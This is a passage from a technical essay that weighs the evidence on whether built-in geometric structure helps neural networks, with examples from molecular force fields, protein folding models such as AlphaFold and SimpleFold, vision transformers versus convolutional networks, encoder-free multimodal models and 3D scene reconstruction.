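The findings on learned rotation support this reading. If imperfect symmetry accounts for 2 per cent of a network's error, removing it directly cuts the error by at most 2 per cent, far too little to explain why eSEN needs so much less compute to halve its error. The symmetry penalty that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried also did not change the slope. Most of eSEN's advantage may come from the detailed angular features that its designers introduced to enforce symmetry. If so, an unconstrained network with equally good features might do just as well.

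This argument is incomplete, though, because the measure that Shen and colleagues use shows how asymmetric the predictions are, but not how much accuracy the network lost by having to learn symmetry. A network might use many of its parameters to learn the same chemistry separately for different orientations. Its predictions would then agree with one another but all be less accurate than they could have been. This loss would appear as ordinary error, and it could grow with scale.

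The studies also measured success differently. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on each molecule once and measured how well networks performed for a given amount of training computation. Bigi and colleagues trained PET for 300 passes over SPICE and judged the finished network by its accuracy and speed. A laboratory that trains one potential and then runs it for billions of steps may accept a longer training run to get a faster network, while one with little computing power for training has good reason to choose eSEN.

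The evidence is strong enough to conclude that a network does not need built-in rotational symmetry to predict energies and forces as well as the best equivariant models. It does not show that leaving the symmetry out takes less computation. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train PET and eSEN on the same molecules across a thousandfold range of computation, with equally careful tuning and the same number of passes through the data, and compare how quickly their errors fall as computation increases.

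## Protein structure: from AlphaFold 2's geometry to plain transformers

Protein folding raises the same question about built-in geometry, but with far less training data. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that usually folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and much of its function depends on that shape. Biologists can read the order of the residues quickly, but determining a shape experimentally can take months or years. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), laboratories had determined the shapes of around 100,000 unique proteins, out of billions of known sequences. Chemists can get more examples of forces between atoms by running more DFT calculations, but at that time no calculation could reliably supply new protein structures.

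### A shape without a simulation

A computer could in principle simulate the chain as it folds, but this has proved very difficult even for medium-sized proteins, because it takes too much computation and the available models of the physics are not accurate enough. AlphaFold 2, the network that Jumper and colleagues built at DeepMind, outputs the positions of the atoms without simulating the folding. For a protein of 384 residues, this takes about a minute on one graphics processor, plus the time to look up related sequences.

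In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, a blind test on proteins whose shapes laboratories had recently measured but not published. Its median error for the proteins' backbones was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

Nobody can look at a row of 384 letters and see how the protein folds, so AlphaFold 2 is a good candidate for superhuman intuition. It reaches its answer by feeding its output back through the same network several times. Jumper and colleagues decoded the unfinished structure at 192 points along the way. One protein reached its final shape within the first few layers, while ORF8, a small protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, kept rearranging almost until the end. In both cases the network refined one guess over a fixed number of steps, which is closer to intuition than to search.

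### What AlphaFold 2 builds in

AlphaFold 2 starts from an alignment, which lists related proteins from other organisms in rows so that matching residues share a column. Suppose residues 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein. A mutation that makes residue 20 larger may do harm unless residue 75 becomes smaller, so the two columns tend to change together during evolution. AlphaFold 2 learns to use such correlations, partly by filling in hidden residues during training, instead of detecting them with a fixed formula. Its accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and improves little beyond 100.

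The network also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of residues, so the table has 147,456 entries for 384 residues. Each entry is a list of numbers that describes how the two residues relate, including how far apart they probably are.

Many tables of distances describe no possible object. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates each pair using the triangles it belongs to. In simplified form, the update is

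zᵢⱼ ← zᵢⱼ + Σₖ aᵢₖ · bⱼₖ,

where zᵢⱼ is the entry for residues i and j, and aᵢₖ and bⱼₖ are learned functions of the entries that connect each of them to a third residue k. These triangle updates make consistent distances easier to learn but do not guarantee them. They also take a lot of computation. With 384 residues there are about 57 million combinations of i, j and k, and doubling the length of the protein multiplies that number by eight.

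The last stage places the residues in space. Each residue has its own frame, meaning a position and an orientation. The network puts a learned point in each frame and uses the distance between two residues' points to calculate the attention between them, which is how strongly they influence each other. Rotating the whole protein does not change that distance, so it does not affect the attention. The network then moves each residue relative to its own frame, which makes the whole step equivariant.

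AlphaFold 2's designers left out some things they knew about proteins. Neighbouring residues are always chemically bonded, but in this stage AlphaFold 2 lets each residue move independently, so the network can correct one part of the structure without moving the rest. The chain often breaks as a result. A penalty late in training and a clean-up step after prediction repair the bonds. AlphaFold 2 also has no formula for hydrogen bonds, yet builds them well. Most of its built-in knowledge is about evolution and geometry, with little about chemistry.

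Jumper and colleagues credit this design with letting the network learn far more efficiently from the limited experimental data.

### AlphaFold 3 drops the frames and keeps the triangles

AlphaFold 3 also predicts the shapes of DNA, RNA and small molecules, alone or bound to proteins. Frames designed for amino acids are awkward for arbitrary molecules, and the developers had also noticed that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's last stage hardly affected accuracy. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, therefore replaced the frames and all equivariant processing with a diffusion module, which learns to recover atomic positions after random noise has been added to them. To predict a structure, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. The training structures are randomly rotated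 so that the module learns to treat all orientations alike.

The new network does much less processing of alignments, but it still has 48 blocks that use triangles to update the table of pairs, largely unchanged from AlphaFold 2. It predicts single proteins more accurately than the previous version, and it also predicts complexes of several molecules. DeepMind's engineers thus found that they could do without built-in handling of rotation, as Bigi and colleagues later found for forces.

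Removing the frames may have made some errors more likely. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong in 4.4 per cent of cases on PoseBusters, a benchmark of proteins bound to small molecules. AlphaFold 2 had learned handedness mainly because its training measured errors relative to each residue's frame. AlphaFold 3 also sometimes places atoms, or even whole chains, on top of one another.

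The diffusion module can also wrongly predict ordered structure in disordered regions. To reduce this, Abramson and colleagues added to the training data structures predicted by an older, more specialised AlphaFold, which represents such regions as long, loose loops. AlphaFold 3 therefore learned part of its behaviour from a model with more structure built into its architecture.

For some targets, AlphaFold 3 also works more like search. Its antibody predictions kept improving as the researchers ran it from more random starting points, up to 1,000, and picked the result with the highest confidence score. On RNA structures from the 2022 round of CASP, it did worse than the best entry that had help from human experts.

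### SimpleFold removes the triangles as well

At Apple, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, removed nearly all of the specialised parts. Their largest network has 3 billion parameters and consists of standard transformer blocks, with no alignments, table of pairs, triangle updates or equivariance. In training, they mix a known structure x with random noise ε,

xₜ = t·x + (1 − t)·ε,

and the network learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the structure. At t = 0 there is only noise, and at t = 1 the structure is complete. To fold a new protein, SimpleFold starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. The sequence guides it in the way that a text prompt guides an image generator. Random rotations again stand in for built-in symmetry.

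SimpleFold outputs coordinates, and distances computed from coordinates are always consistent, so it cannot produce three distances that don't form a triangle. AlphaFold's triangle updates help the network work out which arrangement is right, and the question is whether ordinary attention can learn to do that too.

SimpleFold gets its evolutionary information from ESM2, a language model trained only on protein sequences. The earlier ESMFold also uses such a model instead of an alignment, but it keeps the pairs, triangles and equivariance, so comparing the two separates the value of built-in geometry from that of alignments fairly well. The scores below are average TM-scores, which measure from 0 to 1 how closely a prediction's overall shape matches the true one. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested 183 proteins from CAMEO22 and 70 from the harder CASP14.

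| Model | Evolutionary information | Pairs, triangles and equivariance | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignment | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | Language model | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | Language model | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | Language model | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

The large SimpleFold and ESMFold are best treated as tied. SimpleFold is slightly behind on one test and slightly ahead on the other, and both have a median score of 0.792 on CASP14. They are far behind AlphaFold 2 on CASP14, which suggests that the alignment matters more there than the geometry.

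SimpleFold improved slowly as it got larger. Its CASP14 score rose from 0.674 with 360 million parameters to 0.720 with 3 billion. If the score kept rising at the same rate for each tenfold increase in size, SimpleFold would need to be about 300 times larger than its biggest version to match AlphaFold 2. This may be an underestimate, because the biggest version also had more training data.

SimpleFold has some knowledge of proteins built in, though much less than AlphaFold 2. It groups atoms into residues, restricts some of its attention to nearby residues, and receives a standard shape for each amino acid from a rule-based chemistry program. Its training also penalises wrong distances between neighbouring atoms.

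### A general network with specialised teachers

Only about 160,000 of the roughly 9 million structures used to train the largest SimpleFold model came from experiments. The rest, more than 98 per cent, were AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold predictions from public databases. Wang, Lu and colleagues kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores. They used only higher-quality data in the final phase of training, but well over half of it was also predicted by AlphaFold 2.

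SimpleFold's accuracy is good evidence that a plain transformer can store and compute the relationship between sequence and shape about as well as ESMFold can. But it doesn't show that a plain transformer could have discovered this relationship from experimental structures alone. AlphaFold 2 reaches high accuracy when it trains only on experimental structures. When Wang, Lu and colleagues trained a medium-sized SimpleFold on different amounts of data, it tended to improve as they added predicted structures to the experimental ones.

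Goyal and Bengio's description of priors as training data in disguise fits this case unusually well. AlphaFold 2's built-in structure helped it learn from scarce experimental data. It then produced millions of new examples, from which SimpleFold could learn without that built-in structure. Specialised architecture is therefore unnecessary in the network that makes the predictions today, but it helped produce that network's training data.

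AlphaFold 2 also trained on predicted structures, so this weakness isn't peculiar to plain transformers. An early version predicted the structures of about 356,000 sequences, and the final version drew 75 per cent of its training samples from those predictions. A network can learn something from its own predictions because the trainers make the task harder the second time. The early version used the full alignment, while the final version was given only part of it and had to predict the same structure. SimpleFold has to reproduce AlphaFold 2's predictions with no alignment.

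In chess, knowledge moved in the opposite direction, from Leela's large general network to Stockfish's small specialised one. Once one system has good intuition for a domain, a system with a different design can apparently learn much of it by imitation. Built-in structure may matter mainly for the first system to develop that intuition. If so, it would matter more in the domains where superhuman intuition would be most novel, because those have no earlier model to imitate.

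### Systems that keep or restore structure

The drug-discovery company Genesis Molecular AI has gone back to equivariance. *Pearl* (2025) describes a model that uses an equivariant diffusion module and a large amount of synthetic training data to predict how small molecules sit in proteins. A prediction counts as a success if it is within 2 Å of the measured position and passes a set of checks for physical plausibility. Pearl succeeded in 85.2 per cent of cases on a benchmark called Runs N' Poses and 84.7 per cent on PoseBusters, significantly more than AlphaFold 3. The plausibility checks lowered these rates by only 0.7 and 0.4 per cent compared with judging by distance alone.

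These are the company's own measurements. Genesis also introduced a new training curriculum and a new way of using known structures as templates, so the results do not show how much the equivariant module contributed. Its developers say their field has little data, which is where built-in structure should be most useful, but they also rely on synthetic data to make up for the shortage.

OpenFold3, an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold 3, keeps the pairs and triangles. *ConforNets* (2026) compares a preview version of it with DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 server on proteins that take more than one shape. With five predictions per case, OpenFold3 succeeded on 52.7 per cent of proteins that switch between folds, compared with 40.0 per cent for AlphaFold 3. On proteins that carry molecules through membranes, OpenFold3 succeeded in 24.3 per cent of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 30.0 per cent. The researchers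 ran AlphaFold 3 only once and treat the comparison as a sanity check. It suggests that people outside DeepMind can reproduce the design, but it does not test whether the triangles are necessary.

Engineers are still speeding up the triangle operations. *TurboPairFormer* (2026), by Ran, Lowman and colleagues, presents new code for these operations that lets OpenFold3 train up to 1.73 times as fast as one of its standard implementations. But the computation still grows with the cube of the protein's length, so a plain transformer keeps an advantage on long proteins.

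### Taking away the binding site

A network can predict most structures correctly without having learned why they form. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested this on CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. They changed every residue that touches the ATP to glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removed the side chains that hold the ATP in place, including several whose positive charge attracts it. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models (RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) still put the ATP in the same binding site, in much the same position.

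The researchers then changed the same eleven residues to phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket and force the ATP out. Two of the models left the ATP entirely inside the pocket, while the other two moved it but still favoured the original site. Several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms.

The training data for all four models included CDK2 with ATP. To check whether the models had simply memorized that complex, Masters and colleagues repeated the tests on another protein, MEK1, with a bound drug-like molecule that was not in the training data. Three of the models predicted the molecule's position correctly, and their predictions hardly changed however the researchers altered the pocket. In a larger test of AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes, more than half of the molecules it had placed correctly stayed in place after each kind of change.

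The glycine result is open to objection because nobody measured what the altered proteins do, and the remaining cavity may be a reasonable place for a model to put the ATP if it has to put it somewhere. The phenylalanine result is much harder to defend, because two atoms cannot occupy the same place.

The models do respond to some chemical changes. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a sugar one at a time, gradually removing its ability to form hydrogen bonds. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first change, AlphaFold 3 moved it out more gradually, and Boltz-1 still put the fully altered sugar close to the original site.

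### Proteins that keep their shape on paper

In June 2026 a second group published a similar test for the fold of the protein itself, *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced between 5 and 70 per cent of the residues in each of 200 proteins, choosing the changes that should do the most damage. They compared each new prediction with AlphaFold 3's prediction for the original sequence, and counted a TM-score of at least 0.5 as the same fold.

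AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same fold for single-chain proteins when 40 per cent of their residues had been changed. Whether it had trained on similar proteins made no visible difference. The result also held for 15 proteins that switch to a different fold when certain residues change, even though the researchers targeted those residues. AlphaFold 3's confidence fell only slowly, and with 20 per cent of the residues changed it was still above the usual threshold for a reliable prediction.

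A protein can plausibly keep its fold when many of its residues change, since natural proteins with less than a quarter of their residues in common can have the same shape. But natural selection has removed the mutations that would have ruined those proteins, whereas Feldman and colleagues deliberately chose harmful ones.

ESMFold's predictions changed much more. With 40 per cent of one protein's residues changed, ESMFold's new prediction had a TM-score of 0.29 to its original one, compared with 0.75 for AlphaFold 3. A more sensitive model isn't necessarily more accurate, and Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether ESMFold's predictions for the altered proteins are right.

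In *AlphaInterp*, two of the same researchers (Feldman and Skolnick, 2026) recorded AlphaFold 3's internal activity at four stages for 400 proteins and tested what a simple linear model could predict from it. Information about distances and contacts between residues was concentrated in the table of pairs and became easier to extract as the triangle blocks processed the table. The resistance to mutations also appeared in the table, which hardly changed until the researchers had altered more than 40 per cent of the residues. The problem therefore arises well before the diffusion module places any atoms.

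The alignment was the main cause. Without it, changing just 10 per cent of the residues ruined the prediction. A damaged sequence presumably still resembles its relatives closely enough for a database search to find them, and those relatives all have the original fold. In the earlier study, giving AlphaFold 3 a new alignment for the altered sequence instead of the old one had made little difference.

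The alignment also accounts for much of AlphaFold 3's accuracy. Removing it cut the model's average TM-score on unaltered proteins from 0.94 to 0.54, which may help explain why AlphaFold 2 does so much better than SimpleFold on difficult proteins. Ten related sequences picked at random worked nearly as well as thousands, provided they were varied. Ten near-copies of the protein hardly helped, and unrelated sequences did not help at all.

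Feldman and Skolnick conclude that AlphaFold 3 works much like an advanced system for recognising folds. Simon regarded intuition as recognition, so their conclusion is compatible with AlphaFold 3 having superhuman intuition. But that intuition seems limited to recognising which family of shapes a protein belongs to, and AlphaFold 3 can give the same answer even after a change that would stop the protein from folding.

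### Would more built-in geometry help?

Masters and colleagues argue that such models need stronger built-in knowledge of physics and chemistry. The geometry in AlphaFold 2 would not be enough, because a prediction can rotate correctly with the protein and have consistent distances even if its atoms overlap or it puts ATP in a pocket that can no longer hold it.

The tests are consistent with this. ESMFold, which is equivariant, responds more to mutations than AlphaFold 3, which is not, but AlphaFold 3 becomes just as sensitive without its alignments. Earlier researchers, cited by Masters and colleagues, had also found small, biologically plausible mutations that made AlphaFold 2 predict a very different structure. Its geometry did not stop its predictions from changing too little after important mutations or too much after minor ones. Neither of the recent mutation studies included SimpleFold,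 but it might also be fairly sensitive to mutations because it processes sequences with a language model, as ESMFold does.

Designers could build in something closer to the missing knowledge, such as an estimate of the energy that holds a molecule in a protein's pocket. Pearl's results suggest that a model can learn to avoid nearly all physically implausible positions. But the plausibility checks only test whether a position is physically possible, and a molecule can pass them when placed in a protein that would never bind it.

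The general route would try to solve this through the training data. Laboratories publish the structures of proteins that folded and complexes that formed, so the training data contain very few failures. Jumper and colleagues say that AlphaFold learns to produce the structure most likely to appear in the public databank, which for a ruined sequence may well be the original fold. Training on proteins that fail to fold and molecules that fail to bind might correct this, but researchers would first have to measure them. Even then it may not be enough, since training on examples did not remove KataGo's weakness to rings.

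## Images: convolutions, transformers and specialized encoders

People see very well, and machines were long worse at it, whereas nobody has a fast intuition for how a protein folds. Training data are also far more plentiful for images than for protein structures. For years the best vision networks relied on convolution, but since 2020 researchers have been able to test how much that built-in structure helps, because transformers can now perform the same tasks without it.

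### What a convolution builds in

A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture. For a grey image x and a filter w of three by three numbers, the output at row i and column j is

y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b),

where a and b each run from −1 to 1. The designer has made two assumptions. One is locality, meaning that a pixel's immediate neighbours matter most at this stage. The other is that a pattern worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting everywhere, so the network uses the same nine weights at every position. A layer that instead connected each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 image to as many outputs would need about 2.5 billion weights. Sharing the filter also makes the layer equivariant to shifts.

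Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, removed most of this. Their vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, for example, a 224-by-224 image becomes 196 patches. Each patch contains 768 numbers (three colours for every pixel), which one learned layer turns into a vector. The network adds a second learned vector for the patch's position, and a standard transformer then processes the patches like words in a sentence. Before training, the position vectors contain no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn the layout of a picture from examples.

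### How the ranking reversed

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared these transformers with ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time. The ResNets were more accurate when both learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, but the transformers did better when both learned from a Google collection of 303 million. In a second experiment, on random subsets of the Google collection, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed after training on 9 million images, but better after training on 90 million or more. The best transformer classified 88.55 per cent of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 87.54 per cent for the best ResNet trained on the same collection, and took about a quarter of the chip time to train.

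The trained transformers had learned some of the structure that convolutions build in. Neighbouring patches had similar position vectors, and so did patches in the same row or column. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found no significant improvement from position vectors designed for two dimensions. In the early layers, some parts of the attention mechanism drew only on nearby patches, as a small filter does, while others drew on most of the image, which a small filter cannot do.

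The convolutional networks in this comparison were weak, so the general route's victory looked clearer than it was. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a modernized convolutional network that competed well with the leading transformers. Smith, Brock and colleagues then trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). Their best one reached 90.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after roughly 110,000 core-hours on Google's chips. Other researchers' transformers reached between 90.2 and 90.45 per cent, with an estimated 120,000 to 280,000 core-hours on the same chips. Small differences in these results mean little, because the convolutional design had been optimized for those chips and the transformers had learned from a slightly smaller collection of images.

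Smith and colleagues believe their result reinforces the bitter lesson, because computation and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. But the result supports only part of Sutton's claim, because convolution did not limit these networks even with billions of images. Convolution helped when data were scarce and made little difference when they were abundant, as one would expect if a correct prior substitutes for training data.

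### Measuring learned equivariance

Accuracy alone does not reveal whether a transformer has learned that a shifted cat is still a cat. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured this directly. Suppose T is a shift or rotation by a small amount t. Apply it to the image x, run the network f, undo the transformation on the output, and compare the result with the output for the original image:

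Lf(x) = lim (t → 0) [T⁻¹ f(T x) − f(x)] / t.

This limit is the Lie derivative, and it is zero for a perfectly equivariant network. A classifier's output does not need to be transformed back, since the label of a picture should not change. The researchers squared the result, averaged it over images and divided by the number of outputs to get a single error for each network. They also used the chain rule to calculate how much of the error came from each layer.

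In a test of 410 trained classifiers, the more accurate networks were also more equivariant. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks and transformers did not differ significantly in equivariance. Some transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks, even though convolutional networks have shift equivariance built in.

A convolution guarantees equivariance only for shifts by whole pixels. For smaller shifts, the network's other layers break it through aliasing, the effect that makes wagon wheels appear to turn backwards in films. For example, a row of 16 pixels is too coarse to record a pattern of nine stripes, so it records what looks like seven. When the real pattern moves to the right, the seven false stripes move to the left. Convolutional networks create such false patterns when they shrink an image between layers. The simple nonlinear operations used in nearly all networks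 also create them, by adding detail too fine for the pixel grid. In transformers, the largest single source of aliasing is the step that cuts the image into patches.

Gruver and colleagues found that filtering out fine detail before shrinking an image improved equivariance to shifts, but less than a larger network, more data or a better training procedure did. Two of the most useful training techniques blend pairs of pictures and have no obvious connection with shifts. These comparisons do not show that equivariance caused the higher accuracy, since better training could improve both.

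All the networks were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap was larger for medical images unlike anything in ImageNet. The gap was about the same for convolutional networks and transformers, so building the symmetry into convolutional networks gave no extra protection. The researchers also fine-tuned a pretrained transformer to recognize handwritten digits turned to random angles. Its error rate was 1.14 per cent, lower than that of several networks with rotational symmetry built in, but the best of those had an error rate of only 0.68 per cent. The researchers expected strict symmetry constraints to remain very valuable for molecules, but later studies of molecules have given mixed results.

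### One network or two?

Smith and colleagues mention that transformers have the practical advantage of using similar components for both pictures and text. Because of this, the dispute is now about the larger question of whether a language model that accepts images should have a specialized encoder at all.

In the usual design, a vision encoder turns an image into vectors and passes them to the language model. The encoder is normally trained beforehand. SigLIP 2, a popular encoder, learned from 40 billion image-text pairs. In an encoder-free model, a single simple layer passes raw image patches to the language model, which must learn to process images as well as text.

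For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch, some with an image encoder and some without. Most had between 300 million and 4 billion parameters. The encoders had no earlier training either, so the comparison concerns the design alone. Prediction error fell with computation C at practically the same rate, as C^(−0.0492) without an encoder and C^(−0.0494) with one. Encoder-free models did slightly better at small sizes, trained faster and used less memory. After fine-tuning, an encoder-free model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6 per cent on questions about pictures, compared with 46.8 for one with an encoder.

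They also tried a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks and a learned router sends each token (a word fragment or image patch) to one of them. Many blocks came to specialize in images or text, especially in the first layers, so the general route produced specialized modules without anyone assigning their roles. This learned division worked better than a fixed rule that sent all image patches to one block and all text to another.

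In November 2026, Brown, Hoang and colleagues at Meta and New York University disputed the main result. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, they point out that an encoder brings knowledge from earlier training, adds parameters that only images use, and processes the picture before any text is involved. They varied these three separately, training every part from scratch on the same data and counting the computation of every stage. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, with the same total computation in each row. Each extra component has 0.4 billion parameters.

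| What the designers added | All visual questions (%) | Reading text and charts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder with no earlier training | 44.4 | 38.2 |
| Nothing (encoder-free) | 39.0 | 25.2 |
| A wider and deeper language model | 38.8 | 25.1 |
| Image-only parts in the last eight layers | 35.1 | 23.3 |
| Extra parts in the first eight layers, for images and text | 42.3 | 30.8 |
| Image-only parts in the first eight layers | 45.0 | 36.0 |

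Reserving some early parameters for images helped the network answer questions about pictures, but making the whole network larger did not. The reserved parameters helped even when they did not form a separate encoder. Across language models from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, the encoder-free design needed about three times as much computation to match the design with an encoder.

Pretraining the encoder was unnecessary, since an encoder without pretraining matched four kinds of pretrained encoder when total computation was held equal. Even when the researchers did not count the computation used for pretraining, more pretraining did not improve the answers to visual questions, although it raised the encoder's ImageNet accuracy from 80.4 to 84.4 per cent. Training the encoder to recognize objects therefore did not produce a better representation for other visual tasks.

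Brown and colleagues give two reasons for the conflict with Shukor and colleagues. They think the earlier study may have trained its encoders with too low a learning rate, and that its scaling laws hid the visual deficit by averaging error on image captions with error on text. The second reason seems right, but it does not explain why the encoder-free model also scored higher in Shukor and colleagues' fine-tuning tests on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, by 28.1 to 25.8 per cent. If Brown and colleagues are correct, the learning rate probably accounts for that result.

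### How a model can improve without looking

The averaging problem affects more than one study. A model that predicts captions can lower its error by learning how captions usually go, without using the picture. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) therefore measures the model's error on the same text with the real image, with the image's patches shuffled, and with a plain grey image. The increase in error from real to shuffled measures how much the model learns from the arrangement of the patches, which it needs for reading. The increase from shuffled to grey measures what it learns from colours and textures alone.

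They trained small encoder-free models on 40 billion tokens. On scanned documents, one model's error fell by 0.83 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error, but replacing the picture with a grey one never raised it by more than 0.11, so nearly all the improvement came from learning language. At the end of training, the arrangement of the patches reduced error by 0.06 nats in this model and by 0.70 nats in the same model with a SigLIP 2 encoder. A reduction of 0.70 nats roughly doubles the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, while 0.06 raises it by about 6 per cent. Access to the image raised accuracy on digits in documents from 62 to 90 per cent with the encoder, but by only two or three points without it.

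Ge and colleagues attribute this advantage to the encoder's earlier training, because a copy without that training brought no benefit. Brown and colleagues found that earlier training was unnecessary. The studies probably describe different stages of learning. Ge and colleagues trained their copy for only 8 billion tokens, whereas the main runs of Brown and colleagues used computation equivalent to 56 billion to over a trillion tokens. A pretrained encoder seems to give a large early advantage that an untrained one can make up with more training.

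*Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) reports another intermediate result, using one encoder for both images and speech. Trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, the encoder still scored 1.3 points below separate pretrained encoders, though it had only two thirds as many parameters. Starting it from a small language model improved its reading of text in images, but starting from random weights gave better results on half of the 16 visual benchmarks, including BLINK, by 9.5 points.

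Encoder-free models may also catch up with those that use pretrained encoders. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs in models with up to 44 billion parameters, of which at most 2.4 billion were active for any token. At the largest computing budget included in the fit, the encoder-free design needed about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same error on text that accompanied images, but its error was falling faster. If these trends continue, it will overtake the other design at around 6 × 10²¹ operations, or about twice that for models trained on five times as much data as is optimal for their size. Recent flagship models use around 10²⁵ operations.

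Chen and colleagues expect encoder-free models to catch up with encoder-based ones first on scientific questions, where most of the difficulty lies in the text, and much later on reading, computer screens and photographs. Their forecast assumes that the encoder stays the same size while the language model grows. When Brown and colleagues enlarged both together, the encoder-free models trailed by the same factor at every size.

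Some large models have nevertheless closed most of the gap without an encoder. Ge and colleagues applied their test to three released encoder-free models: Google's Gemma 4 12B, NEO and Mono-InternVL. The arrangement of document images gave these models 0.53 to 0.76 nats of information, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with encoders. All three had far more training than the encoder-free models in the controlled studies, so the result shows that the design can learn to read images, but not that it learns efficiently.

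### What developers have chosen

Developers have not settled on one design. According to Brown and colleagues, Kimi K3 trains its vision encoder from scratch together with the language model, while Meta's Muse Glimmer keeps a pretrained encoder frozen. Gemma 4 has no encoder. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling as an encoder-free model, but its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has a 292-million-parameter encoder.

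None of these is a closed flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so we can't tell from the list how the strongest systems process images. Inkling's change of direction is weak evidence against encoder-free designs, since a company may add an encoder to save computation in a small model. In their own comparison, Brown and colleagues favour a compromise that puts image-only parameters in the first layers of the language model. This design answered questions about as well as one with an encoder and started its replies sooner.

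### Recovering three dimensions

Built-in geometry ought to be most useful for working out the three-dimensional shape of a scene from several photographs, because the geometry of cameras is exact. Suppose two parallel cameras stand 10 centimetres apart and a point appears 20 pixels further left in one picture than in the other. If the cameras' focal length is 1,000 pixels, the distance to the point is

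1,000 × 0.1 / 20 = 5 metres.

Usually nobody knows where the cameras were. A classical pipeline works this out using geometry that people wrote into the program. It finds matching details in the pictures, estimates the camera positions, and calculates where each detail lies in space. It then projects these points back into the pictures and repeatedly adjusts all the cameras and points until the projections fall as close as possible to the observed details.

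*VGGT* (2025) introduced a transformer that predicts the same quantities directly. *Quantized Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2025) explains that a pretrained image encoder such as DINOv2 turns each photograph into vectors, and the network adds one vector for the camera and four that collect other information. The network's layers alternate between attention within each photograph and attention across all of them, according to *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026). Separate output modules then predict the results, which *VGGT-DP* (2025) lists as the depth of every pixel, its position in space, the paths of points from photograph to photograph, and nine numbers for each camera (four for rotation, three for position and two for field of view).

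The predictions overlap, since the camera and a pixel's depth determine the pixel's position in space. A classical pipeline calculates positions this way, so its points and cameras are consistent by construction. Separate output modules can disagree slightly, much as AlphaFold 2's table of distances can include three that cannot form a triangle.

VGGT gets its geometry mostly from training rather than from its architecture. *Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks* (2026) contrasts it with ordinary vision transformers, which learn to recognize what a picture contains, because VGGT was trained to reconstruct cameras, depths and points from collections of three-dimensional scenes. People chose the geometric quantities it would learn and supplied the correct answers, so Sutton would presumably still see a good deal of human knowledge in it.

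VGGT produces its output in a single pass, which makes it a better example of machine intuition than the classical pipeline. A person looking at ten holiday photographs of a square can tell roughly where the photographer stood, but cannot state each camera's rotation or the depth of every pixel, both of which VGGT estimates. Later researchers have reused VGGT's internal representation of space to control robots, as in *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping*, which keeps VGGT's learned weights, and *VGGT-DP*.

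### Reasoning about rooms

Answering questions about a space is a different skill from measuring it. *Thinking in Space* (2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about videos of indoor scenes. Some ask for a number, such as the size of a room, and others ask where objects are relative to one another. People scored 79 per cent on average, 33 points more than the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. On questions about the arrangement of a room or the order of events, people scored between 94 and 100 per cent. The models came much closer to human scores when estimating sizes and distances.

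By August 2025, GPT-5 had outperformed people on part of the test. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that it was better than people at estimating the sizes of objects and rooms, but worse at imagining a scene from another viewpoint and at questions that combine several skills. The study suggests that GPT-5 had learned typical sizes from its training data. People use the same shortcut, which can work without reconstructing the room in the video.

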